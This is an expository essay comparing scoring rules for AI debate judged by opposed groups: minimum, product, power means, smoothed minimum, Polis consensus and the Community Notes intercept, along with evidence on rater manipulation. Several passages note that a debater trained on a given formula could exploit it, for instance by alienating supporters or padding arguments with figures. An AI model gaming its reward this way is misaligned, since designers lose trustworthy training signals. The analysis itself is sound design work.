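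If 40% of each change in the running example survives, support a month later looks like this:

| | Left | Right | Change since before the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 74% | 24% | +14, −6 |
| Even argument | 60.8% | 41.2% | +0.8, +11.2 |
| Strong but uneven argument | 72% | 38% | +12, +8 |

The worst-off group's score is still higher for the even argument on final agreement and for the strong but uneven one on change. But the even argument no longer has a majority on the Right, which was its main attraction. If the effects of some kinds of argument fade faster than others, the ranking could change too. A designer could pay some of the judges to answer again after a month and check whether the immediate scores predict the later ones.

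### The judges a debater has reason to work on

With a pooled majority vote on final agreement, a debater on the popular side mainly needs to keep enough of the judges who already agree with it. If 80% of the panel agrees at the start, it can lose 29 percentage points and still win. Its opponent could make an excellent case, convert a quarter of that majority and still get no reward, so neither debater learns much from the result. Scoring change gives both debaters a reason to address every judge who might move.

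As with a pooled vote, a debater rewarded for average change would concentrate on the people who are easiest to move, even if most of them belonged to one camp. In the open conversations that Velez and colleagues studied, people who had supported a basic income moved by 0.42 standard deviations, and people who had opposed it moved by only 0.22. Measuring change doesn't make a debater address both groups, and the one-sided argument's +35 on the Left shows how well a debater can do by pushing them apart.

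It may also be easier to make people less sure of what they believe than more sure. The study *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that they could increase it. If the same holds in debates, a debater scored on changes in confidence would do better to raise doubts among judges who disagree with it than to try to make those who agree more confident.

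Scoring a debater by the smallest change in any group forces the debater to try to persuade every group, but it can give absurd results when one group already agrees. Suppose one argument keeps the Left at 95% and moves the Right from 10% to 60%, so its smallest change is zero. Another argument moves the Left from 95% to 96% and the Right from 10% to 12%. The second argument wins because its smallest change is one percentage point. The designer could avoid this by ignoring small changes in any group whose support is already above, say, 80%, while still penalizing large drops in that group's support.

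## Taking the minimum or the product across groups

An equal-weight average still lets a debater make up for losses in one group with gains in another. The minimum rule and the product rule make that much harder. With two groups:

minimum score = the smaller of a(Left) and a(Right)

product score = a(Left) × a(Right)

With more groups, the minimum is the lowest of all the support rates, and the product multiplies all of them together. On final agreement in the running example, the two rules pick different winners:

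| | Left | Right | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0.18 |
| One-sided argument | 95% | 15% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Even argument | 62% | 58% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Strong but uneven argument | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.45 |

Both rules rank the one-sided argument last and score it below the starting position, whereas the equal-weight average put it 10 points above. The two rules rank the other two arguments differently. The even argument scores eight points higher on the Right, and the strong but uneven one scores 28 points higher on the Left. The minimum rule counts only the eight-point difference, so it ranks the even argument first, while the product rule counts both differences and ranks the uneven one first.

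### From the average to the minimum

Both rules are closely related to a family of formulas called power means, which also includes the equal-weight average:

power mean = (average of each group's support rate raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the groups with the lowest rates have more influence. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for n groups is the nth root of the product of their rates. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest rate.

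| | Average (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | p = −1 | p = −5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 55.0% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 17.2% | 15% |
| Even argument | 60.0% | 60.0% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 58% |
| Strong but uneven argument | 70.0% | 67.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% | 50% |

Taking a root doesn't change the order of the scores, so for a fixed set of groups the product rule and the geometric mean always pick the same winner. The even argument's score hardly changes across the table because its two rates are close. The strong but uneven argument loses 20 points and drops below the even argument at about p = −2.9.

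One mathematical reason to choose a rule from this family is that, as *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) reports, only power means satisfy a set of standard requirements. For example, a group's gain must never lower the score, swapping the groups' names must make no difference, and multiplying every rate by the same number must leave the ranking unchanged.

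Values of p above 1 favour the groups that give the most support. As p goes to infinity, the score becomes the highest rate in any group, and the one-sided argument would win with 95%. *Optimal Voting* (2026) says this case largely represents unfairness, and includes it mainly because it belongs to the family. When p is below 1, shifting a point of support from a group with a high rate to one with a low rate raises the score. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) cites this property, which economists call the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, as the reason to keep p at or below 1.

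Within that range, it is hard to say how much the exact value of p matters. Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. They suggest computing a small set of policies so that, for any p, at least one scores close to the best possible. In a public health example, three policies were enough to guarantee 60% of the best score at every p. A debate designer could train a few debaters with different values of p and compare their arguments before choosing one.

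In the running example, the choice between the even argument and the strong but uneven one matters less than the change of winner suggests, because each scores at least 86% of the best available result at every p of 1 or below. But the one-sided argument falls to 26% of the best result under the minimum rule.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) compared rules of this kind using small groups of people in the UK. Participants wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted 16 possible consensus statements for each group. Another model predicted how much each participant would agree with each draft, and the aggregation rule used those predictions to select one to show the group. Selecting by the average, the product or the minimum of the predictions made no reliable difference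 to the participants' average agreement or to the lowest agreement in the group.

The drafts may have been too similar for the rule to matter, since a statement written to please everyone in a group rarely pleases four people a lot and strongly displeases the fifth. A debater in training isn't limited to 16 similar drafts, so its arguments can change much more to fit whatever the rule rewards.

### What the minimum rule rewards

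Like the equal-weight average, the minimum rule and the product rule give every group equal power, however many judges it has. The minimum rule also gives every group a veto, because a debater's score can't exceed its support rate in any one group. The veto is useful when a group objects to being insulted, but much less useful when a group would reject any argument for the debater's side. If no argument can win more than 5% of the Right, every argument scores 5% or less, and the debater learns almost nothing from the Left's verdicts.

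In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used the minimum rule to find common ground among Americans on how AI assistants should behave. They compare it to the "Rawlsian" approach in economics, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. But they object that the least agreeable group dominates the score and that group size makes no difference.

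Their own results show how much the rule can leave out. They measured support for three sets of guidelines, and two of them, on medical advice and vaccine information, illustrate the problem:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 78% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74.6% |
| Vaccine information | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% | 78.1% |

The vaccine guidelines have nine points more support among Democrats and four more among independents, and only two points less among Republicans. Both have a minimum of 72%, so they get the same score despite these differences.

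In a debate, this can lead to very bad trades. Suppose a debater rewrites the strong but uneven argument so that it wins 51% of each group. Its score rises from 50% to 51%, but it loses about 23 of the 60 Left judges and gains, on average, less than half a judge on the Right.

### The pull towards bland arguments

Specific claims usually please some people more than others, so the minimum rule often gives a debater a reason to leave them out. Take the even argument, with 62% on the Left and 58% on the Right. Suppose the debater could add a concrete proposal, such as a number of work visas, that would gain 20 points on the Left and lose one on the Right. The minimum would fall from 58% to 57%, so a debater trained on it would drop the proposal. The product would rise from 0.36 to 0.47.

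If the debater applies the same test to every possible claim, it keeps only those that don't reduce its support in the least supportive group. On a bitterly contested question, few claims may remain.

Debate partly protects against blandness. A debater has to argue its assigned side, so it can't win by changing the subject to something everyone likes. If it avoids taking a position, its opponent can point that out. A precise motion also helps, because a vague one lets a debater defend only the least controversial reading of the motion.

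Konya and colleagues warned about bland statements after the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues. They suggest developing an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is and combining it with the agreement score. That seems reasonable for choosing among statements people have already written. But an AI debater could learn to exploit the measure during training, for instance by adding precise figures barely relevant to its case.

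Scoring belief change may be a better answer, since an argument that changes nobody's beliefs scores zero. In the running example, the even argument's smallest change is only two points.

### Breaking ties and smoothing the minimum

Another reply is to use leximin, which keeps the minimum rule but breaks ties by comparing the next-lowest groups. The vaccine guidelines would then beat the medical ones, because their next-lowest support rate is 76%, compared with 74% for the medical guidelines. But support rates rarely tie exactly, and leximin still ranks 51% in both groups above 90% in one and 50% in the other.

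*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a related formula that counts the other groups even when there is no tie. Without its constant factors, it becomes:

score = lowest rate + w × next-lowest rate + w² × the rate after that, and so on

Here w is a number between 0 and 1. If w is 0.1, a point gained in the more supportive of two groups counts a tenth as much as a point gained in the other. An argument with 90% in one group and 50% in the other then beats an argument with 51% in both, by 59 to 56.1. The even argument still beats the strong but uneven one, by 64.2 to 59, and keeps its lead until w reaches about 0.29.

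A smoothed minimum has a similar effect without sorting the groups. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, describe a general formula for combining groups' rewards. The part of it that runs from the average to the minimum is:

smoothed minimum = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−k × support rate))

This is close to the average when k is near zero and close to the minimum when k is very large. With k = 10, the one-sided argument scores 21.9%, the even argument 59.8% and the strong but uneven one 56.8%. The argument with 51% in each group scores 51%, so it no longer beats the strong but uneven one. A gain in any group raises the score, but by less the further that group is ahead of the others.

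Some smoothed minimums lack this last property. In 2023, Konya and colleagues proposed a weighted average in which a group's weight shrinks exponentially as its lead over the least supportive group grows. If we ignore group sizes, the formula for two groups simplifies to:

score = lowest rate + gap / (1 + e^(k × gap))

When the gap between the two rates is already large, further gains in the leading group lower the score, because that group's weight falls faster than its support rises. With k = 10, the strong but uneven argument scores 50.7%, with 90% support on the Left and 50% on the Right. If its support on the Left dropped to 63% and the Right stayed the same, the score would rise to 52.8%, so a debater trained on this formula would learn to alienate some of its own supporters.

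More usefully, the same formula can take account of group sizes without simply pooling the votes. One option is to weight each group by the square root of its share of the judges. If there are two groups and one has a tenth of the judges, that group gets a quarter of the weight. A designer could use these weights with an ordinary average or with the smoothed minimum that Srewa and colleagues describe.

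### Max-min training of language models

Researchers have also used the minimum as a training target for chatbots. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained language models to do as well as possible for the group that they serve worst. The method has four steps:

1. Learn a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, assign each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, refit the models and repeat.
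2. Find the group that gets the lowest average reward from the current language model.
3. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
4. Go back to step 2, since a different group may now be the worst off.

In one test, GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. A language model trained on that reward model beat its untrained version in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With max-min training, those win rates were 57.5% and 60%.

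Across three datasets, max-min training left the majority's win rate at most about one point below the best result from a single reward. The tests used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Helping one group without hurting another would probably be harder with political groups that want opposite things.

Mukherjee and colleagues later found that the method performs poorly when one group has supplied much less data than another. If the group with the least data is also the worst off, the least reliable reward model guides the training. They got better results by having the groups' reward models share what the groups have in common.

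*MPO* (2025) connects max-min training with the more familiar practice of training on a weighted sum of rewards. The lowest rate in any group equals the lowest weighted average across groups that any choice of weights can produce, because the average is lowest when all the weight is on the least supportive group. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), max-min training and similar methods make the aggregation rule more explicit, but some of this work is not yet settled practice.

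Evidence is mixed on whether training on the minimum helps the worst-served group. Srewa and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to match the answers that people in different countries gave to opinion surveys, treating each country as a group. When the model had to rank the answers by popularity, the worst-served country's scores under three reward measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.41, 0.44 and 0.41 after training on the minimum. They were 0.40, 0.47 and 0.44 after training on the average.

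Srewa and colleagues prefer their own adaptive rule, which gives more weight to groups that the model has served poorly so far. But no rule did best on every measure, and many differences were small. They acknowledge that it may be relatively easy to satisfy different groups on these surveys.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) offers an alternative, which is to compare each group's outcome with the best outcome that group could have had. A simple version for debate would divide each support rate by the highest rate any available argument gets in that group. In the running example, those highest rates are 95% on the Left and 58% on the Right. The lower of the two groups' results is then 26% for the one-sided argument, 65% for the even argument and 86% for the strong but uneven one.

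With this change, a group that is nearly impossible to persuade no longer keeps every score close to zero. But the designer has to estimate the best achievable rate in each group, and each group's veto is weaker. If no argument persuades more than 5% of judges on the Right, one that persuades 5% counts as a complete success there.

The designer also has to decide whether to take the minimum in each debate or after averaging each group's scores over many debates. Suppose a debater gets 90% on the Left and 30% on the Right in half of its debates, and the reverse in the other half. Its average is 60% in each group, so the minimum of the averages is 60%, but the average of the minimums is only 30%. Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum of each group's average over many prompts, so this debater could insult one side in every debate and still score 60%.

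Kim and colleagues note that the choice depends on whether individual runs or long-run totals matter more. To reward arguments that work across groups in every debate, a designer should take the minimum within each debate, but support rates from a single debate are noisier, especially in small groups.

### The product rule in Polis

Polis uses the product rule to find statements that all of its opinion groups tend to support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. Small and colleagues give the formula:

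estimated support in a group = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number of votes)

group-informed consensus = the estimates for all the groups multiplied together

The extra 1 and 2 are pseudocounts, which add two imaginary votes, one in favour and one not. They make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted yet, so the software avoids dividing by zero. They also pull estimates based on few votes toward one half. If none of three voters agrees, the estimate is 20%, and if all three agree, it is 80%. Pseudocounts have little effect in larger groups. The one-sided argument's six supporters out of 40 on the Right give an estimate of 16.7% instead of 15%.

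Pseudocounts matter more for a product than for an average. Without them, if only one member of a group had voted on an argument and rejected it, the whole score would be zero, however well the debater did in the other groups.

Pseudocounts weaken a small group's veto. Suppose 90% of one group supports an argument and the other group rejects it unanimously. The product is 0.18 if the rejecting group has three voters, but 0.02 if it has 40. Group size therefore somewhat affects the score, although it would not affect the product of the true rates.

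The Computational Democracy Project expects the score to favour options with 70–80% support in every group over options that a couple of large groups push through. It does so only if enough of the remaining group objects. With three groups, 75% support everywhere gives a product of 0.42. An option with 95% support in two groups scores higher unless its support in the third is below about 47%, so it would still win if the third group were evenly split, but not if that group were united against it.

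### What a point of support is worth

When support in one of two groups rises by a point, the product rises by 0.01 times the other group's rate. If the Left is at 80% and the Right at 20%, a point gained on the Right adds 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, and a point gained on the Left adds 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. One point on the Right is therefore worth four on the Left. In general:

value of a point on the Right / value of a point on the Left = a(Left) / a(Right)

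This ratio changes with the debater's position. When support is 62% on the Left and 58% on the Right, a point on the Right raises the product as much as 1.07 points on the Left, so the product rule behaves much like an average. At 95% and 15%, a point on the Right raises it as much as 6.3 points on the Left. The debater always has some reason to persuade both groups, and the further one group's support falls below the other's, the stronger the reason to persuade that group.

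The calculation also shows why the one-sided argument scores below the starting position. Under the product rule, only proportional changes in support matter. The argument multiplies support on the Left by about 1.58 but halves it on the Right, so the product falls by about a fifth.

*GTAlign* (2025) trains language models with a reward equal to the square root of the product of two measures, the user's welfare and the model's. This doesn't test the formula on opposed groups, but the reason for choosing it also applies to them. The formula rewards balanced improvement, and the score is zero if either measure is zero.

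### When the number of groups changes

A raw product gets smaller as the number of groups grows. An argument with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups, 0.34 with three and 0.17 with five. Polis can find two to five groups, so a statement's score could drop sharply just because the software split one group in two.

The geometric mean fixes this by taking the nth root of the product for n groups, which gives 70% in all three cases. With raw products, debates with fewer groups would tend to produce higher rewards and have more influence on training, so a designer who compares debates with different numbers of groups, or averages rewards across them, should use the geometric mean.

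The geometric mean still depends on how the designer divides the judges into groups. Suppose we split the Left into two halves that both give the strong but uneven argument 90%. The Left now counts twice, and the geometric mean rises from 67% to 74%. The minimum stays at 50%, because duplicating a group doesn't change the lowest rate.

### Multiplying changes of mind

Support rates are never negative, but belief change can be, and the product of two negative changes is positive. Suppose a hectoring argument lowers support from 60% to 40% on the Left and from 30% to 15% on the Right. Its score is −0.20 × −0.15 = 0.03, more than five times the score of the even argument, which gained support in both groups and gets 0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056.

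The product can also give a debater a lower score for persuading more people. If a debater is going to lose 15 points on the Right, gaining 35 points on the Left gives a score of −0.053, while gaining only 10 gives a higher score of −0.015.

These problems arise because the method assumes that its inputs aren't negative. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) states this condition for the geometric mean, and Kim and colleagues define power means only for strictly positive numbers. There are several possible repairs:

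| | Change (Left, Right) | Product of changes | Losses set to zero | Shifted product | After ÷ before, multiplied | Smoothed minimum of changes (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | +35, −15 | −0.053 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.79 | −8.1 points |
| Even argument | +2, +28 | +0.006 | 0.006 | 0.33 | 2.00 | +8.2 points |
| Strong but uneven argument | +30, +20 | +0.060 | 0.060 | 0.39 | 2.50 | +23.8 points |
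| Hectoring argument | −20, −15 | +0.030 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −17.8 points |

Setting losses to zero removes the reward for driving both groups away. But then losing one point in a group gets the same score as losing 30, so a debater that is doing badly gets no indication of how to improve.

The shifted product adds 1 to each change and divides by 2, so every number falls between 0 and 1. This ranks the four arguments sensibly, but it mostly removes the protection for the group that is losing out. An argument that changed nothing would score 0.25, so the one-sided argument earns a reward despite losing half its support on the Right.

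A designer can also divide each group's support after the debate by its support before, and multiply the results. A score of 1 means no overall change. This method ranks arguments on the same side of the same question exactly as the product rule does on final agreement, because it divides every product by the same starting value of 0.18. It is useful mainly for comparing debates with different starting points. Groups that start near zero need pseudocounts, and even then a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. Using odds instead of support rates would rank the one-sided argument above the even one, as averaging log-odds did.

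For belief change, the smoothed minimum looks like the best of these repairs. It works with negative numbers, and a larger loss always lowers the score. It also helps when one group already agrees. In the earlier example, an argument that kept the Left at 95% and raised the Right from 10% to 60% lost to one that raised the Left by one point and the Right by two. With k = 10, the first argument scores 6.9 points and the second 1.5.

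## Scoring by the matrix-factorization intercept

Every rule so far needs a support rate for each group, so someone has to decide where to divide the groups. Community Notes avoids this by placing raters along a line instead of in groups. It scores each note by its intercept, the approval that remains after the model accounts for raters' leniency and viewpoints. A debate designer could score arguments the same way.

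### A line through the judges

Selvam and colleagues point out that once every judge's position and leniency are fixed, estimating the two remaining numbers for a new argument amounts to fitting a straight line. We plot each judge's position on the horizontal axis and the judge's verdict, adjusted for leniency, on the vertical axis, then draw the line that comes closest to the points. The slope is the argument's slant (the item factor from the earlier section on learned groups). The line's height at position zero is the support the model predicts from a judge with no lean either way. The argument's intercept is that height minus the average rating across all judges and arguments.

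In the running example, all the judges in a group share a position, so the best line passes exactly through the two groups' support rates. If the Left is at −1, the Right is at +1 and everyone is equally lenient:

height at zero = (a(Left) + a(Right)) / 2

slope = (a(Right) − a(Left)) / 2

| | Slope, Left at −1 and Right at +1 | Height at zero, Left at −1 and Right at +1 | Height at zero, Left at −0.2 and Right at +0.8 |
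|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | −0.40 | 55% | 79% |
| Even argument | −0.02 | 60% | 61% |
| Strong but uneven argument | −0.20 | 70% | 82% |

With the groups equally far from zero, the height is just the equal-weight average, which is much more lenient than a minimum.

The last column shows what happens when one group is closer to zero. In general, if the Left is a distance l from zero and the Right is a distance r on the other side:

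height at zero = (r × a(Left) + l × a(Right)) / (l + r)

Each group's weight increases with the other group's distance from zero, so the group nearer zero has more weight. With the Left at −0.2 and the Right at +0.8, the Left has 80% of the weight, and the one-sided argument scores much higher than the even one.

### Where zero falls

Only the penalties on large parameter values determine where zero falls on the scale of judges' positions. The ratings can't determine it, because we could add the same number c to every judge's position, subtract c times each argument's slope from its intercept, and leave every prediction unchanged.

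If the model penalized only the judges' positions, it would put zero at the average judge, because that minimizes the sum of their squared positions. With 60 judges on the Left and 40 on the Right, the Left would be at −0.4 and the Right at +0.6, or at some multiple of those numbers. The height at zero would then be 0.6 × a(Left) + 0.4 × a(Right), which is the pooled vote, so the factor model would preserve the majority's advantage.

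Penalizing the intercepts counteracts this. Suppose the judges have rated two arguments, one with 90% support on the Left and 10% on the Right, and the other with the reverse. If zero is at the average judge, the arguments' heights are 58% and 42%. If zero is midway between the groups, both heights are 50%, so both intercepts are zero and incur no penalty. A heavier penalty on intercepts pulls zero more strongly towards the midpoint, provided that the judges have rated arguments leaning in both directions.

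A designer who learns judges' positions from a ballot can instead shift the positions so that the two camps are equally far from zero, and then keep them fixed.

### Penalties, the threshold and the limit on slant

X's rule is stricter than a simple cutoff on the intercept. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X's core model currently requires a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a slant between −0.5 and +0.5. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero slant. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam and colleagues put the global mean at 0.17 and a typical rater's leniency at another 0.17, so a note with an intercept of 0.40 has a predicted rating of 0.74 from a typical rater with zero slant.

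The penalties matter most when support for a note could reflect either broad appeal or slant. Suppose 20 judges of typical leniency all approve of an argument. In one case they are split between −0.5 and +0.5, and in the other they are all at −0.5.

| | Intercept with X's penalties | Intercept with both penalties equally light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 judges at −0.5 and 10 at +0.5 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 20 judges at −0.5 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

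If both penalties are light, unanimous support from one camp is enough to pass the threshold. X penalizes intercepts much more heavily than slant, so the model attributes most of that support to slant. Adding more judges at −0.5 wouldn't help much, because the intercept never rises above 0.29 however many of them approve. Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they would rather miss some good notes than publish bad ones.

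Here is how the running example does with the same penalties, with all 100 judges voting, the Left at −0.5 and the Right at +0.5:

| | Intercept | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 0.20 | −0.75 |
| Even argument | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Strong but uneven argument | 0.33 | −0.38 |

None of the three arguments would qualify, and the one-sided argument would also fail on slant. An argument with equal support in both groups would need about 78% in each to qualify. But one with 100% on the Left and 55% on the Right would also pass both tests, so even X's rule lets high support in one group make up for low support in the other.

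The effect of the limit on slant also depends on how widely the model spreads the judges. With the judges at −1 and +1, the one-sided argument has a slope of −0.40, which is within the limit of 0.5. A designer who borrowed that limit without checking the scale of the judges' positions could find that it has no effect.

### Why a well-liked note may need more ratings

The penalty on intercepts also makes the score depend on how many people have rated a note. Take what is left of each rating after subtracting the global mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint, and call it the adjusted rating. If a note has k ratings and their average adjusted rating is r, the intercept that minimizes the squared errors plus the penalty is:

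intercept = r × k / (k + 8.97)

The penalty works like 8.97 imaginary ratings of zero. Laprevotte gets that number by multiplying X's penalty of 0.15 by the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. Requiring an intercept of at least 0.40 and rearranging gives:

r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 / k)

| Ratings | Average adjusted rating needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
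| 200 | 0.42 |

A "helpful" rating from a typical rater with no relevant viewpoint has an adjusted value of 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. A note with only such ratings therefore needs 14 of them to be published, and ten are not enough.

This protects against publishing a note because of a few lucky ratings, but it holds back many other notes. Laprevotte found that 33.7% of 529,847 unpublished notes that met the core model's other main conditions had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in this position, 44.3% received no more ratings from eligible raters after the first day. Since November 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

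The volume effect can be avoided. Selvam and colleagues describe another convention, in which the penalty grows with the note's own number of ratings. The intercept is then always r / 1.15, so the average needed is 0.46 whether a note has ten ratings or 200. The drawback is that notes with few ratings are treated no more cautiously than notes with many.

### The original test on Twitter users

Community Notes began in January 2021 with a supermajority rule that required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team that built the programme, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that adding up votes would have been too easy to manipulate because the data and code were open to everyone. They also wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful.

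Wojcik and colleagues tested the replacement with survey experiments. They showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets, added a note for a random subset, and asked whether people agreed with the tweet's main claim. In December 2021, with 7,387 respondents and 38 notes, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree than people who saw no note, compared with 22% less likely for notes chosen by the supermajority rule. Respondents also found the factorization's notes more helpful than those from the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

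The 41% figure is probably too high. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. In April 2022 they ran a new survey with 15,935 respondents and 46 notes, and the reduction was 26%. Part of the difference may have come from the April survey's lower threshold for including notes. That survey also had no supermajority notes for comparison. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the notes corrected people's beliefs, but weaker evidence of how much bridging added.

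A separate test during normal use of Twitter found that people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Debate designers rarely have this kind of evidence, but they could get some by showing high-scoring arguments to people outside the panel and testing what those people then believe.

### When approval lowers a score

With this method, an extra approval can hurt a note, which should never happen. Laprevotte shows that an approval counts against a note near the threshold if the approval's adjusted value is below 0.40. This happens when the rater is very lenient or shares the note's slant, because the model already predicted the approval.

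Suppose a note has 50 ratings with adjusted values that add up to 23.6. Its intercept is 23.6 / 58.97 = 0.4002, which is just high enough to pass. Another rater then approves of the note, with an adjusted value of 0.36. If the note's slant stays the same, its intercept drops to 23.96 / 59.97 = 0.3995, and it no longer passes.

Contributors who rate a note "helpful" presumably don't expect their rating to count against it. One could still defend this result, because an approval that the model fully predicted is little evidence of a note's broad appeal, and an average should fall when a below-average value is added.

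Selvam and colleagues prove that a rejection can also raise the score. Suppose the 20 approving judges at −0.5 from the earlier table are joined by one judge at −1 who rejects the argument. The line now has to slope up from the rejection on the far left to the approvals on the moderate left, and it keeps rising to zero, where its height is the intercept. With X's penalties, the intercept increases from 0.245 to 0.279, compared with only 0.250 if the new judge had approved. The effect requires judges who are tightly clustered on one side and a new judge who is further out on the same side. Selvam and colleagues expect it to be rare, and X's requirement for approval from both sides should make it rarer still.

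A debate with a fixed panel avoids the problem of extra approvals, because the number of verdicts doesn't change with the argument's popularity. The other problem can still arise if the panel is badly balanced. Suppose a panel has only two groups, at −0.8 and −0.2, and there are no penalties. The line has to extend beyond both of them to reach zero:

height at zero = 1.33 × support at −0.2 − 0.33 × support at −0.8

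A debater would then gain a third of a point for each point of support it lost in the more extreme group. The designer can prevent this by including judges on both sides of zero in every panel.

### Simulations of suppressed notes

On X, nobody knows which notes deserve publication, so the algorithm's mistakes are hard to count. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided this problem by using simulated data. They gave each note a true helpfulness and slant, generated ratings from simulated raters, ran X's public code on the ratings and compared its decisions with the truth.

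When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm worked very well. It left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. The researchers then tested it with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. Roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes went unpublished, even though every rater was honest. That share exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarized, nearly 80% of those published were unhelpful.

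Small minorities of dishonest raters could do much more damage. If about 12% of raters consistently rated helpful notes as unhelpful, without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes. If they targeted only notes with one slant, it took about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and notes with the opposite slant were largely unaffected. When raters were more polarized, or mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

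X has a filter that removes raters who disagree too often with the final decisions. In the simulations, it worked when dishonest raters were rare, but when they made up more than about 12% of raters, they shifted the decisions so much that the filter no longer caught them. The simulations left out other safeguards, including the random sampling of raters described earlier, so these thresholds probably overstate how fragile the live system is.

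People do organize to bring notes down. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. The account that posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The timing suggests the appeal worked, although a note can also lose its status through ordinary ratings. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals from this Telegram channel and one other.

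### Giving some raters more weight

One response is to stop treating all raters as equally informative. Goyal and colleagues add a number for each rater called quality sensitivity, which measures how closely the rater's adjusted ratings follow the notes' estimated quality. A note's quality is then a weighted average:

quality = sum of (sensitivity × adjusted rating) / (sum of squared sensitivities + penalty)

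If every sensitivity is 1, this is the ordinary intercept. A rater who goes by party loyalty alone, or who approves of everything, gets a low sensitivity because a note's quality doesn't affect their ratings.

Goyal and colleagues fitted this model to 45 million ratings of about 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The typical rater kept a weight of about 1, while the bottom 1% had 0.48 or less. The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy. When the researchers added simulated attempts to suppress particular notes, the squared change in those notes' scores was 8–39% smaller than under the original model.

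The researchers had no true measure of quality, so they measured the saving in ratings by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones. A model could do well on this test by converging quickly on a wrong answer. The researchers also tried synthetic data with known answers. With 30% bad raters, the error fell from 0.194 to 0.143, which supports the method if real raters resemble the simulated ones.

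Rewarding agreement can also change how people rate. In September 2022 the programme began tying contributors' standing to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who stayed moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

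Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people in the minority rate as they expect the majority to. That is plausible, but Twitter also launched the feature more widely in the United States that October, as Baxter and colleagues discuss. An influx of new raters and notes could have changed the estimates too. Comparing people who were active before and after rules out only part of that explanation, because the notes they rated also changed.

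Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving raters more weight the more reliably the full model, including its estimate of each note's quality, predicts their ratings, whether or not they agree with the majority. This improved predictions of held-out ratings. Goyal and colleagues had considered weights of this kind and rejected them because the most predictable raters are often the strictest partisans. In their data, the weights rose sharply with how extreme a rater was, which is a serious drawback for a method meant to reward appeal across camps.

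For most debate panels, equal weights look safer than either proposal. To test whether quality sensitivity is stable, Goyal and colleagues estimated it separately from two halves of each rater's record. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Most judges won't read 50 debates, so their weights would mostly reflect chance. A judge who noticed a real flaw that everyone else missed might also lose influence for it.

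### Publishing by precedent

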